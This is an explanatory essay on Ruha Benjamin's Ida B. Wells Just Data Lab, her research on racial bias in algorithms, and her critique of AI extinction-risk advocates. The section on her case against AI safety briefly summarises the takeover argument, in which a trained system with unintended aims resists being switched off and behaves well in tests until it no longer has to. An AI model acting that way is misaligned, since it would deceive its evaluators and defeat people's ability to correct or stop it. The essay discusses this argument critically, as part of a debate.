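# Ruha Benjamin and Princeton's Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab

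## Who is Ruha Benjamin, and what does her lab at Princeton do?

Ruha Benjamin (born 1978) is an American sociologist who studies how science, medicine and technology affect social inequality, especially racial inequality. She holds an endowed chair in African American Studies at Princeton University, where she founded and directs the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab. Undergraduates there work with community organizations and artists on questions of data and justice. Her best-known book, *Race After Technology* (2019), is about racism in automated systems. She also criticizes much of what technologists say about AI and human extinction.

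Benjamin earned a BA from Spelman College, a historically Black women's college in Atlanta, in 2001 and a doctorate in sociology from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008. The career summary in the MacArthur Foundation's *Ruha Benjamin* then lists two years of postdoctoral work on genetics and society at UCLA and a post in sociology at Boston University from 2010 to 2014, with a visiting year at Harvard in between. Bonette (2024), in *Professor Ruha Benjamin Named Among 22 MacArthur Fellowship Recipients*, noted that she has taught at Princeton since 2014.

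She traces her interests further back, to the Marshall Islands, where her family moved when she was in her mid-teens. Ong (2026), in *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI*, reported that Benjamin told an audience in Singapore about an American military community with golf courses and tidy lawns on Kwajalein Atoll, and the crowded poverty close by on Ebeye, among islanders who had lived through atomic testing. "These aren't parallel universes," she said. "One requires the other." Much of her later work applies that thought to technology, asking who is harmed by an innovation that benefits somebody else.

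Benjamin's first book, *People's Science* (2013), follows California's stem cell program and examines why the people researchers recruit so often lack access to the resulting treatments. *Race After Technology* (2019) introduced the term "New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce racial inequality while their promoters present them as more objective or progressive than what they replace. She also edited *Captivating Technology* (2019), a collection of scholars' work on how innovation and containment work together, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Ruha Benjamin*. In *Viral Justice* (2022), which is partly a memoir, she argues that small local efforts, such as those of doulas and tenant organizers, can add up to large changes. *Imagination: A Manifesto* (2024) is about whose ideas of the future get built.

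In October 2024 the MacArthur Foundation gave Benjamin one of that year's 22 fellowships, which newspapers call "genius grants". In its citation, which appears in Princeton University's *Princeton Professor Ruha Benjamin awarded MacArthur ‘genius’ grant* (2024), the foundation praised her for "championing the role of imagination in social transformation" and for her criticism of technology.

### Bias, safety and extinction

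Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system that scores, sorts or predicts makes systematic errors or produces unequal outcomes for some groups of people. According to Ong's report, one example Benjamin gave in Singapore was the algorithm British authorities used to grade students who could not sit their A-level exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. It gave students at working-class and more diverse schools lower grades than it gave wealthier, whiter students.

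AI safety is research and policy meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Part of the field concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The usual worry is that people will build systems they cannot control, and that those systems will act on aims nobody intended.

Researchers who study AI bias and those who study extinction risk have often been at odds, even though bias seems like one of the harms that AI safety should cover. Many who study bias think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom automated systems are hurting now. Many who study extinction answer that a catastrophe can deserve attention before it happens, and that an irreversible one leaves no chance to learn from the first case. Bias researchers can collect a system's decisions and count the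 errors for each group of people. Extinctions can't be counted this way, so researchers who study the risk have to reason from forecasts, theory and the behavior of today's models. Benjamin is on the side of those who study bias, and she challenged those focused on extinction in her Tanner Lectures, part of a long-running university series on human values.

Benjamin's Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab focuses on teaching and public scholarship, and it produces guides, reports, teaching materials and art. It does no technical AI safety research, such as testing advanced models for dangerous abilities or designing methods to control them.

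### How the lab began

The lab started as a one-day workshop. In the 2018–19 academic year, Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, which supports humanities research that uses computers, ran a "Year of Data" with more than twenty events. Benjamin, then a faculty fellow at the center, helped plan several of them, including an opening symposium with the scholar Lauren Klein and the artist Mimi Onuoha.

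Safiya Noble gave the keynote lecture on 6 December 2018. Her book *Algorithms of Oppression* grew out of a Google search she made in 2011, according to the Center for Digital Humanities' *Safiya Noble Speaks on "Algorithms of Oppression" at Year of Data Keynote* (2018). She typed "black girls" while looking for a present for her niece, and the results shocked her. She later argued that commercial interests and the near-monopoly of a few search engines together produce results that discriminate against people of color, especially women of color.

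Benjamin convened the first meeting of what was then called the JUST DATA Lab the next day, Friday 7 December, in the center's rooms at Firestone Library. She had invited activists, artists, teachers and researchers to write teaching material. The Center for Digital Humanities' *Introducing the JUST DATA lab* (2018) set out three sessions, on housing and economic justice, policing and abolition, and public health and the environment. In each, a presenter would bring a dataset, review what scholars had written about it and suggest a hands-on exercise. Respondents would then ask how a teacher or community group might use the material. The guests included Sam Sinyangwe, Mutale Nkonde and Carla Shedd. Benjamin meant to use the results in a new Princeton course and to put the syllabus online for free.

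Some sources give other founding dates for the lab, probably by mistake. The Center for Digital Humanities' *JUST Data Lab* puts the Year of Data in 2017–18, but the center's *Year of Data* page puts it in 2018–19, the only year that fits a keynote in December 2018. The MacArthur Foundation says Benjamin has directed the lab "since 2020", when the lab took on its first large project.

### Why it bears Ida B. Wells's name

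By the summer of 2020 the lab had added the name of Ida B. Wells-Barnett (1862–1931), the Black journalist and suffragist who investigated lynching in the decades after Reconstruction. White Southerners commonly defended lynching as a punishment for rape. Wells tested that defense in *The Red Record* (1895) by sorting the deaths by the offense the mob had alleged. She took her counts from the *Chicago Tribune*, a white-owned newspaper, so that her opponents could not accuse her of inventing them. In most cases the mob had not alleged rape. People had been killed over accusations of theft or arson, over quarrels, and sometimes for no stated offense.

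Wells disputed the explanation for the deaths, not their number, and she could do so because her figures included the mobs' own accusations. In Princeton University's *Not JUST Data*, Cierra Robson, a former student of Benjamin's who became the lab's associate director, called the book "an early example of using data for anti-racist ends."

Robson also said there that the lab's name is supposed to highlight that "no data are actually objective". Taken literally, that fits Wells badly, since her case depended on numbers that the other side had to accept. Benjamin is more careful in the same article, saying that researchers should be "as rigorous about the stories as they are the statistics". Her example was the early news of Covid-19. Black Americans and other people of color were going to hospital and dying at higher rates, and in April 2020 a government official responded by urging them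 to "step up" and avoid tobacco, alcohol and drugs. Benjamin objected to the story told about these rates, which blamed the people who were suffering. That story was harder to refute than the one Wells faced, because a count of deaths by race does not include their causes. Anyone who wants to show that jobs, housing and medical care explain the gap needs data on those too, and finding it was roughly the task Benjamin gave her students.

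### How the lab works

The Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab is in Princeton's Department of African American Studies. Undergraduate research associates do most of the work in small teams, each partnered with a community organization. They aim to publish free resources that teachers and organizers can use. According to its *Get Involved* page, the lab can hire only Princeton undergraduates and does not take volunteers.

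Trina Swanson, who joined just after graduating in 2020, described the lab's routine in the Center for Digital Humanities' *Inside the JUST DATA Lab with Trina Swanson ’20* (2020). Her team of four worked on Covid tests and treatments. They followed the news and the data, met regularly with the larger group, and interviewed activists and organizers about what was already happening locally. They planned to settle on a product with a partner organization later in the summer, perhaps a toolkit or an opinion article. Swanson liked this approach because her courses had left "an uncomfortable distance" between discussions of marginalized people and those people's lives.

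Benjamin has directed the lab throughout. The other people whom the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab has named on its home page came mostly between 2021 and 2023:

| Date | Person | Role |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2021 | Cierra Robson | Associate director; she had held that title on the lab's pandemic project in 2020 |
| June 2021 | Mimi Onuoha | First artist-in-residence |
| July 2021 | Philip V. McHarris | Postdoctoral scholar, through a Princeton fellowship program |
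| By May 2022 | Payton Croskey | Creative content director |
| By June 2022 | Kenia Hale | Emerging scholar |
| 2022–23 | Chanika Svetvilas | Artist-in-residence |

The artists had money and time to make new work. In October 2021, Onuoha, who had spoken at the Year of Data symposium, showed a short film that the lab and its co-sponsors had commissioned. Svetvilas spent a year on *Anonymous Was the Data*. She surveyed Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders with mental health conditions about stigma and access to care, then used their answers to shape 3D-printed prescription bottles. The bottles went on show at Princeton in September 2023 with drawings, video and sculpture.

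The Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab credits only sponsors within Princeton, and no technology companies or outside foundations. It lists the Office of Information Technology, the Center for Digital Humanities, the Lewis Center for the Arts and its own department as past sponsors. It also thanks the University Center for Human Values, the School of Public and International Affairs and several academic departments, among others. The lab gives no amounts, but some of the grants were evidently small. A "Magic Grant" from the Humanities Council in 2020, for example, paid for two more student researchers.

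### What the students made

The Pandemic Portal of 2020 is the largest project and the best documented. About 40 undergraduates worked on it that summer, in ten areas that ran from housing and prisons to mutual aid and the arts. The name comes from an essay by the novelist Arundhati Roy, "The Pandemic Is a Portal". Garaffa (2020), in *2020 Rapid Response Grant*, described several of the results:

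- The housing team and the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project wrote a playbook to help tenants use what power they had during the pandemic.
- The education team and the South End Technology Center in Boston interviewed high school students over Zoom about remote learning. The students reported less motivation, worse mental health and more trouble learning, and some had siblings to look after or no quiet place to work.
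- The healthcare team wrote a guidebook on Black maternal mental health and postpartum depression.
- The testing team made a toolkit for Black readers on Covid tests and on protecting their health information.

Another group worked with Stop LAPD Spying, a Los Angeles coalition that opposes police surveillance. They asked whether the government's tracking of Covid cases could feed predictive policing or help the authorities deport undocumented people. Princeton University reported that the students charted how some government contractors had misused data in the past and wrote advice on how residents could protect themselves. Their findings give reason to worry, but do not establish that anyone used Covid records in these ways.

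It is hard to tell how much good the Portal did, especially for the communities. Garaffa credited the teams with an "extensive impact", but gave no count of tenants who used the playbook or clinics that adopted the guidebook, and the published accounts come from Princeton itself. The education interviews rely on students' own reports, with no comparison group. The project does look like a success as training for undergraduates, and the students said so warmly.

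In February 2021 the lab announced a partnership for that spring with Mijente, a Latino organizing group, and an immigration defense fund. Since 2018 Mijente has campaigned against companies whose products help the US government find, detain and deport immigrants. Batista (2025), writing for the group, named Palantir, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The lab's description of its work includes "mapping the work of companies engaged in immigrant surveillance", which very likely refers to this partnership. In the same sentence the lab also lists tools for formerly incarcerated owners of small businesses, but it names no partner or date for that project. It presents no finished product from either project alongside the description.

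More material survives from the spring of 2022, when Croskey and Hale led a team on what they called liberatory technology. The Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab's *Liberatory Technology + Digital Marronage* defines this as tools that support the freedom and wellbeing of marginalized people, especially Black people, outside capitalism and colonial power. Marronage was the flight of enslaved people to form free communities. Each week the team read about one kind of technology, such as facial recognition, voice assistants or social media, and collected versions that organizers might want to use. They published the collection online, along with a zine and a proposal for a tool of their own. They noted that in some weeks they found few liberatory examples and discussed harmful ones instead. The lab does not endorse the tools in the collection.

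The lab then ran a Tech Freedom School in 2022 and 2023. The name recalls the Freedom Schools that civil rights workers opened in Mississippi in 1964. Word in Black, a news collaborative of Black publishers, profiled the 2022 school in August of that year, and researchers from the 2023 school presented their work at a conference on technology and civic education. The lab's own notices don't include a curriculum or the number of students.

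### Is the lab still active?

Benjamin was still a Princeton professor when she gave a keynote lecture to a full house at the Singapore Writers Festival on 22 November 2026. She also wrote a paper with Jennifer Jacobs and Croskey, by then a doctoral student in California, for a leading conference on human-computer interaction in April 2026.

There is little evidence on whether the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab is still active. The last event with a year on its events page is Svetvilas's exhibition of September 2023. A conversation on policing and data "from Los Angeles to Hyderabad" is listed above it, dated only 8 March; its position suggests 2024 or later. The Civic Tech Guide's online directory entry, *The IDA B. WELLS Just Data Lab* (2022), lists the lab as "Active" and was last edited in 2025, but an editor may have left an old label in place. The Center for Digital Humanities, where the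 lab first met, named its first four affiliate labs in May 2026, and its *CDH announces inaugural Affiliate Labs* (2026) does not include the Just Data Lab. That may mean little, since affiliate status recognizes current partnerships with the center and the Just Data Lab is based in another department.

The lab has a website, a founding director and a record of work up to 2023. Its home page and events page show no projects, appointments or events dated 2025 or 2026, and no notice of closure. The lab may be dormant, or it may be teaching students without announcing it.

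## How does Benjamin argue that technology reproduces racism, and does the evidence bear her out?

In *Race After Technology*, Benjamin examines search engines, cameras, police software and other systems of the 2010s. She argues that a computer system can continue racial discrimination even when none of its builders meant harm, and that people find this discrimination harder to challenge because a machine produces it.

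### The argument, step by step

Past discrimination shapes records of whom the police arrested, whom banks lent to and how much hospitals spent on each patient. Engineers train a system on those records and choose what it should predict, and that choice reflects what they and their employers care about. The system's scores then repeat the old patterns. Officials and customers tend to treat the scores as neutral because they come from a calculation, and people who lose out can't identify a prejudiced individual to complain about.

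In the book's introduction, *The New Jim Code*, Benjamin illustrates this with names. In a well-known experiment, employers called back applicants with White-sounding names 50 percent more often than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding ones. Computer scientists at Princeton tested a popular algorithm that had learned from text people had written online, and found that it linked White-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones.

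The phrase "New Jim Code" adapts the title of Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, a book about American prisons. Jim Crow was a character in an 1832 minstrel show, and the name later became shorthand for legal segregation in the South. Alexander argued that mass imprisonment had created a new racial caste without mentioning race. In her account, the state labels people "criminals" and may then legally discriminate against them. Benjamin takes from her the idea that a neutral label can have the same effect as an explicit racial rule. But the system Alexander describes depends on officials who claim not to see race, whereas Benjamin thinks some technologies can record race openly and still keep their reputation for objectivity.

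The linguist John McWhorter argued in *Time* that machines cannot be racist, because they have neither brains nor intentions. Benjamin (2019), in *Engineered Inequity*, replies that racism does not need intentions. She argues that an indifferent insurance adjuster who feeds credit scores into a formula can perpetuate old discrimination just by doing her job, and that people who could change a harmful design but don't are responsible for the result. This makes the dispute about outcomes, which researchers can measure. It also applies the word "racism" to both a hateful employer and a careless programmer, though stopping them would take quite different remedies.

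### Four forms of the New Jim Code

In *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice*, the book's last chapter, Benjamin names four forms of discriminatory design and places them on a spectrum from "obvious" to "oblivious".

Engineered inequity is design that openly ranks people and so strengthens existing hierarchies. Benjamin's example is Beauty AI, a 2016 contest that its organizers advertised as the first with robot judges. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries sent in selfies. The software, trained on photographs that people had labeled, scored wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin color and other features. Thirty-eight of the 44 winners were White, and the organizers admitted that "the robots did not like people with dark skin". Benjamin relies here on press reports and the contest's website, and she doesn't give the number of White entrants. That number matters because if 80 percent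 of the entrants were White, for instance, a contest that ignored color would pick about 35 White winners on average, not far short of the actual 38. In an otherwise admiring review, *Discriminatory data*, Bonhomme (2020) also found it unclear how far technology "can or does codify beauty".

Default discrimination arises when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In *Default Discrimination*, Benjamin (2019) discusses the risk scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica journalists had examined. The formula made mistakes about Black and White defendants at roughly the same rate, but it wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as White defendants. The questionnaire behind such scores has no question about race, but it covers criminal history, jobs, money and neighborhoods, all of which racism has affected.

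Northpointe, the company behind the score, answered that it was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for Black and White people. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their data science students, include research that shows why both sides could be right. Suppose the police rearrest 50 of every 100 people in one group and 30 of every 100 in another, and that in both groups "high risk" means a 60 percent chance of rearrest and "low risk" a 20 percent chance. The score must then label 75 people high risk in the first group and 25 in the second. It wrongly flags 30 of the 50 people in the first group who are not rearrested, or 60 percent, and 10 of the 70 in the second, or 14 percent. As long as the rearrest rates differ, no imperfect score can be equal on both measures.

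Benjamin questions the rearrest rates, because police find more crime where they look harder for it. She adds that a prediction that matches the current crime rate is "still unjust", and suggests comparing predictions with each group's share of the population. Her claim is too strong as a general rule. Kusner and Loftus, whose 2020 article in *Nature* is in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, note that men commit more violence than women, so equal arrest rates would be a strange test of fairness. Her point about the data is better, because arrests measure policing as well as crime, and a formula can't separate the two without another measure of crime.

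Coded exposure covers technologies that fail to see Black people properly or expose them to too much scrutiny. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak's "Shirley cards" used a picture of a White woman to set the standard for exposing color film, so darker faces came out underexposed. Black parents complained about their children's school photographs, but Benjamin writes in *Coded Exposure* (2019) that the industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained about pictures of their products.

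Technological benevolence refers to products that are promoted as a cure for some injustice but do harm of their own. Electronic ankle monitors, for example, let people live at home instead of in jail, but they also bring surveillance into the home. A monitor is probably better than jail for someone who would otherwise be held there, but worse than no monitor for someone a court would otherwise have released without one.

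### The health-care algorithm

The best evidence for Benjamin's argument appeared in *Science* a few months after her book. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for programs with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places in these programs were scarce. At the hospital in the study, the algorithm automatically picked out patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

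The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Obermeyer and colleagues also had health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, so they could check how ill the patients were. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, but White patients had 3.8.

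The difference came from spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate how sick Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. They first simulated a swap, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, the figure in the study's abstract. They also trained new algorithms to predict different things, which is closer to what a company could do in practice, and got smaller changes:

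| What the algorithm predicted | Black share of the top 3 percent | That group's share of all costs | That group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share. It also identified more of the illness that the programs were supposed to manage, so in this case the fairer algorithm was also more effective.

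This fits the New Jim Code closely. The designers left race out and made a choice that looked reasonable and was standard in the industry. A hospital that checked the scores against costs would have found almost no racial bias.

*Science* printed Benjamin's commentary, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, in the same issue. She asks readers to imagine that Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five, goes to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 and gets a score from a cost-based algorithm. The score is too low, so the hospital sends her home, and by the time she returns her cancer has advanced too far. The real Lacks died too, after the hospital admitted her to its "Negro wing". Benjamin argues that segregated care helped produce the low spending that algorithms later learned from.

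She also objects to some of the study's wording. She writes that Black patients do not so much "cost less" as they "are valued less", and she locates the problem in medicine's lack of trustworthiness rather than in patients' lack of trust. She wants tools that assess how institutions create risk, rather than tools that score individuals.

In her commentary, Benjamin gives a cause that the study's figures don't establish. Obermeyer and colleagues listed several possible reasons for the spending gap, including transport, work and child care, doctors' prejudices, and distrust dating back to abuses like the Tuskegee syphilis study. They also cited a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors, so something about the encounter with the doctor does matter. But nobody measured how much of the $1,801 gap came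 from each cause. Benjamin could reply that racism lies behind most of the causes, including poverty, and she would have a good case historically, but billing records alone can't show it.

### Can engineers fix it?

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, drew a more hopeful lesson in a December 2019 *New York Times* essay, "Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People". The study supports him well. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the algorithm's target to combine health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

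The doctors did much less to correct the bias, although they could see patients' records and make their own choices. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

An algorithm may be easier to fix than a person, but only after its owner lets someone examine it. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access. Most companies keep their algorithms secret, and as Benjamin points out, outside researchers usually can't identify what produces an unequal result.

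Benjamin's more basic answer is that a technical fix can leave an unjust purpose intact. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash, which made it better at photographing dark skin. This solved the photographic problem with the Shirley cards, but South Africa's apartheid government used the camera for the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go. Benjamin recounts how Black Polaroid employees in the United States led a protest against this and activists kept up the pressure for seven years until the company left South Africa.

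Some computer scientists agree with her. Kusner and Loftus, who develop methods for making algorithms fairer, warn in the same *Nature* article that more accurate predictive policing would not settle many of the ethical concerns about criminal justice, and might hide them. This argument is weaker for the health-care algorithm, because extra nursing for very sick people is a good purpose. A better target removes most of the unfairness in who gets a place, but it does not create more places or make up for the lower spending on Black patients elsewhere.

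### Exam grades and painful knees

Ong reported that Benjamin, speaking in Singapore, said the British A-level algorithm of 2020 reproduced inequities "encoded in the geography of the city or the nation". England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, it set the predicted grades aside and awarded grades in line with the school's recent results, adjusted for the students' earlier exam results. For very small classes, which were more common in private schools, it kept the teachers' predictions, which were usually more generous.

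Ofqual's figures support Benjamin on class. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and 2 points at comprehensives. The algorithm also reduced the share of students with a C or better, relative to teachers' predictions, by 10.4 points among the poorest students and 8.3 points among the richest. The official evidence does not support her on ethnicity. When Ofqual later compared otherwise similar students, it found no systematic bias against ethnic minorities or poorer students. But many students were angry that a brilliant student at a school with weak results might be unable to get a top grade, and that kind of comparison can miss this problem.

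The case also fits badly with Benjamin's claim that appearing objective protects a system from challenge. Students protested immediately, and the government abandoned the algorithm four days after the results came out.

She has praised another algorithm, which reads knee X-rays. Black patients with arthritis report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained an algorithm to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the grade a doctor would give. The standard grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the algorithm's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The algorithm had evidently picked up real damage that the standard grades missed, so causes outside the knee explain less of the gap than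 those grades might suggest. As in the health-care study, the choice of what to predict can matter more than the rest of the design, but here the algorithm exposed a bias in human practice.

### A general pattern, or a selection of bad cases?

*Race After Technology* mostly draws on other people's studies and on journalism, and some of its examples are thin. One is a single tweet, whose writer joked that she knew Google Maps had no Black engineers after it read "Malcolm X Boulevard" aloud as "Malcolm Ten". Benjamin calls the error a form of "digital gentrification", though she also explains that teaching a computer to read Roman numerals had been hard-won progress. One mispronounced street name is weak evidence about Google's staff or its priorities.

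Kearse, in The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology*, described Benjamin as treating technologies as "vessels of history" instead of keeping to technical explanations. This approach is good for finding out what an example means, but it can't show how common such examples are. To measure that, researchers would have to choose systems without knowing the results in advance and count the fair ones too. Benjamin does not claim that every system is biased. In *Engineered Inequity*, she answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether all technological prediction has racist effects.

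The health-care case generalizes to some extent. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the industry applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, and actuaries who reviewed the ten most widely used algorithms judged them by how well they predicted cost. Any of them could have had the same fault.

Language models are easier to test, since researchers can change a name or a label and keep everything else the same. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied the description of the patient. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQ. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as having high incomes. These results are broadly what Benjamin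 would predict, although more urgent care is not always worse care.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen job applicants. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and a limit on how many people to interview, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black over White applicants and women over men. Benjamin probably would not have predicted this result. The models still discriminated by race, but not in the direction of the older inequality, perhaps because companies had trained them to avoid it. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably remove the gap, but Karvonen and Marks brought it below 2.5 percent by changing how the models represented race and gender internally. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of these effects may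 have changed.

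## What is Benjamin's case against AI safety and existential risk, and how strong is it?

*The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (Benjamin, 2024), an essay published in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in October 2024, is about technology leaders and thinkers who present themselves as guardians of humanity's future. Benjamin calls them the artificial intelligentsia. She recalls a talk she gave eight years earlier at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about computer systems that discriminate by race. Afterward, a mathematician politely agreed that this mattered, then assured her that AI would "eventually show us how to address these problems". She was struck by his earnest faith in technology, which the more powerful artificial intelligentsia also profess.

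She extended the argument in two Tanner Lectures at Harvard on 9 and 10 April 2025, and returned to it in Singapore in November 2026. It contains four claims, and a reader can accept some without the others:

- AI companies gain power when the public believes that AI might end the world.
- The artificial intelligentsia's habit of ranking intelligence, and people's lives, comes from eugenics.
- Stories of doom and stories of paradise both treat technology as if it developed by itself.
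- Talk of extinction draws attention away from people who are suffering now.

None of these settles whether advanced AI could actually kill everyone. The technical argument that it could is roughly as follows. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their behavior line by line, so they can't be sure what aims a system has learned. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off. A capable enough system with the wrong aim might therefore resist control, and might behave well in tests until it no longer had to. People dispute every step. Benjamin does not address these steps in the long interview that Hesselbein (2025) published as *Imagining, Critiquing, and Doing*, and press accounts of her lectures include no answer to them either. Her essay is mainly about the values of the people who build AI.

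### Who gains from the warnings?

In the first Tanner Lecture, Benjamin said that if "AI evangelists" can persuade the public that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) is "possible, imminent, dangerous", people may feel they have to entrust their fate to those same evangelists. She concluded that hype and doom are "two sides of the same Bitcoin". The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* reproduced the passage. In the essay, she adds that AI safety teams and principles are multiplying partly to hoard power and resources. Harvard University's *Future doesn’t have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin* reports that she told the audience that billionaires who build bunkers against an AI apocalypse "are not reliable stewards of the collective good".

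This argument has considerable force. A company that warns that its product could destroy humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is. In May 2023 the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they continued to build AI. Such warnings can also lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google fired after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, made this accusation in October 2026. Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that she called the companies' approach "a ploy for regulatory capture" and wants existing laws to hold them liable.

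But many of the people giving the warnings don't work for the companies, or have left them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His warning was reported well beyond the AI industry, including by AfroTech, a technology site with a mostly Black readership, in *Ex-Anthropic And OpenAI Researcher Warns That AI Could 'Kill Us All'* (Gowdy, 2026). A month later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). A company that was using doom as advertising would be very unlikely to want its engineers to take that advice.

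Outsiders have interests too, including their careers and reputations, and donors who made their fortunes in technology have paid for much of the research on extinction risk. So Benjamin could widen her charge from the companies to the whole movement, but she would lose the simple explanation that people talk about doom in order to sell AI.

Warnings about extinction may not be an especially good way to move the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilizing them in every demographic group, and the risks to jobs and children were the strongest. Impressing investors and ministers is a different task, though, and a message that fails to mobilize people can still make them defer to experts.

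Benjamin's argument about motives can help people decide whose word to discount, but it would not show that the danger is unreal, even if everyone who warned about extinction stood to profit. A roofer who says that your roof leaks has a financial interest in your believing it, which is a reason to get a second opinion, but he could still be right. If the danger is real, self-interested companies are even less suitable guardians. Either way, her argument supports having someone independent assess the risk.

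### The eugenics argument

Eugenics was the movement to "improve" humanity by ranking people's worth and controlling who had children. Benjamin uses the word more broadly. In a 2024 interview with Hendrix, *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin*, she described a "eugenics imagination" that ranks groups and treats some people as "more disposable than others". According to the Mahindra Humanities Center's *The Tanner Lectures with Ruha Benjamin* (2025), she charges that the artificial intelligentsia are reviving an idea of intelligence as "quantified, fixed, and ranked", and that their rhetoric echoes a "eugenic calculus" in which the weak must be sacrificed so that the strong survive.

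The history behind this is real. In *Intelligence: a history* (2017), the philosopher Stephen Cave traced how Western thinkers since Plato used claims about intelligence to decide who should rule. Men used these claims against women, and colonizers used them against the people they colonized. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", set out to measure mental ability, and intelligence tests later expressed the ranking in numbers. Cave suggested that men who grew up believing the cleverest should rule would naturally fear a cleverer machine.

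In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more specifically that seven overlapping movements, whose names form the acronym TESCREAL, inspired the pursuit of AGI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. The movements include transhumanism, which aims to improve human bodies and minds with technology; effective altruism, which looks for the ways of doing the most good; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. One direct link to eugenics is Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a founder of longtermism whose institute shared offices with effective altruists.

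Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, that the acronym lumps together people who disagree about basic questions. Some of them want to build AGI quickly, and others want nobody to build it. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain what those people do.

Another problem with arguing from ancestry is that sound work can have the same ancestry. Galton also developed correlation and regression, and later eugenicists built much of modern statistics. The researchers who found racial bias in the health-care algorithm used methods with this history, and their result is sound. A history of ideas can reveal assumptions people had stopped noticing, such as that intelligence is a single quantity or that having more of it entitles someone to rule, but it can't show whether a particular machine will escape control. The technical argument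 requires only systems that are better than people at a few useful things, such as breaking into computers and making plans, so it doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, extended the charge to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk, and accused them of hiding a radical transhumanist agenda behind talk of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares may well hope for a transhuman future, but they are asking governments to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, and a person who finds transhumanism repellent could support that for ordinary reasons.

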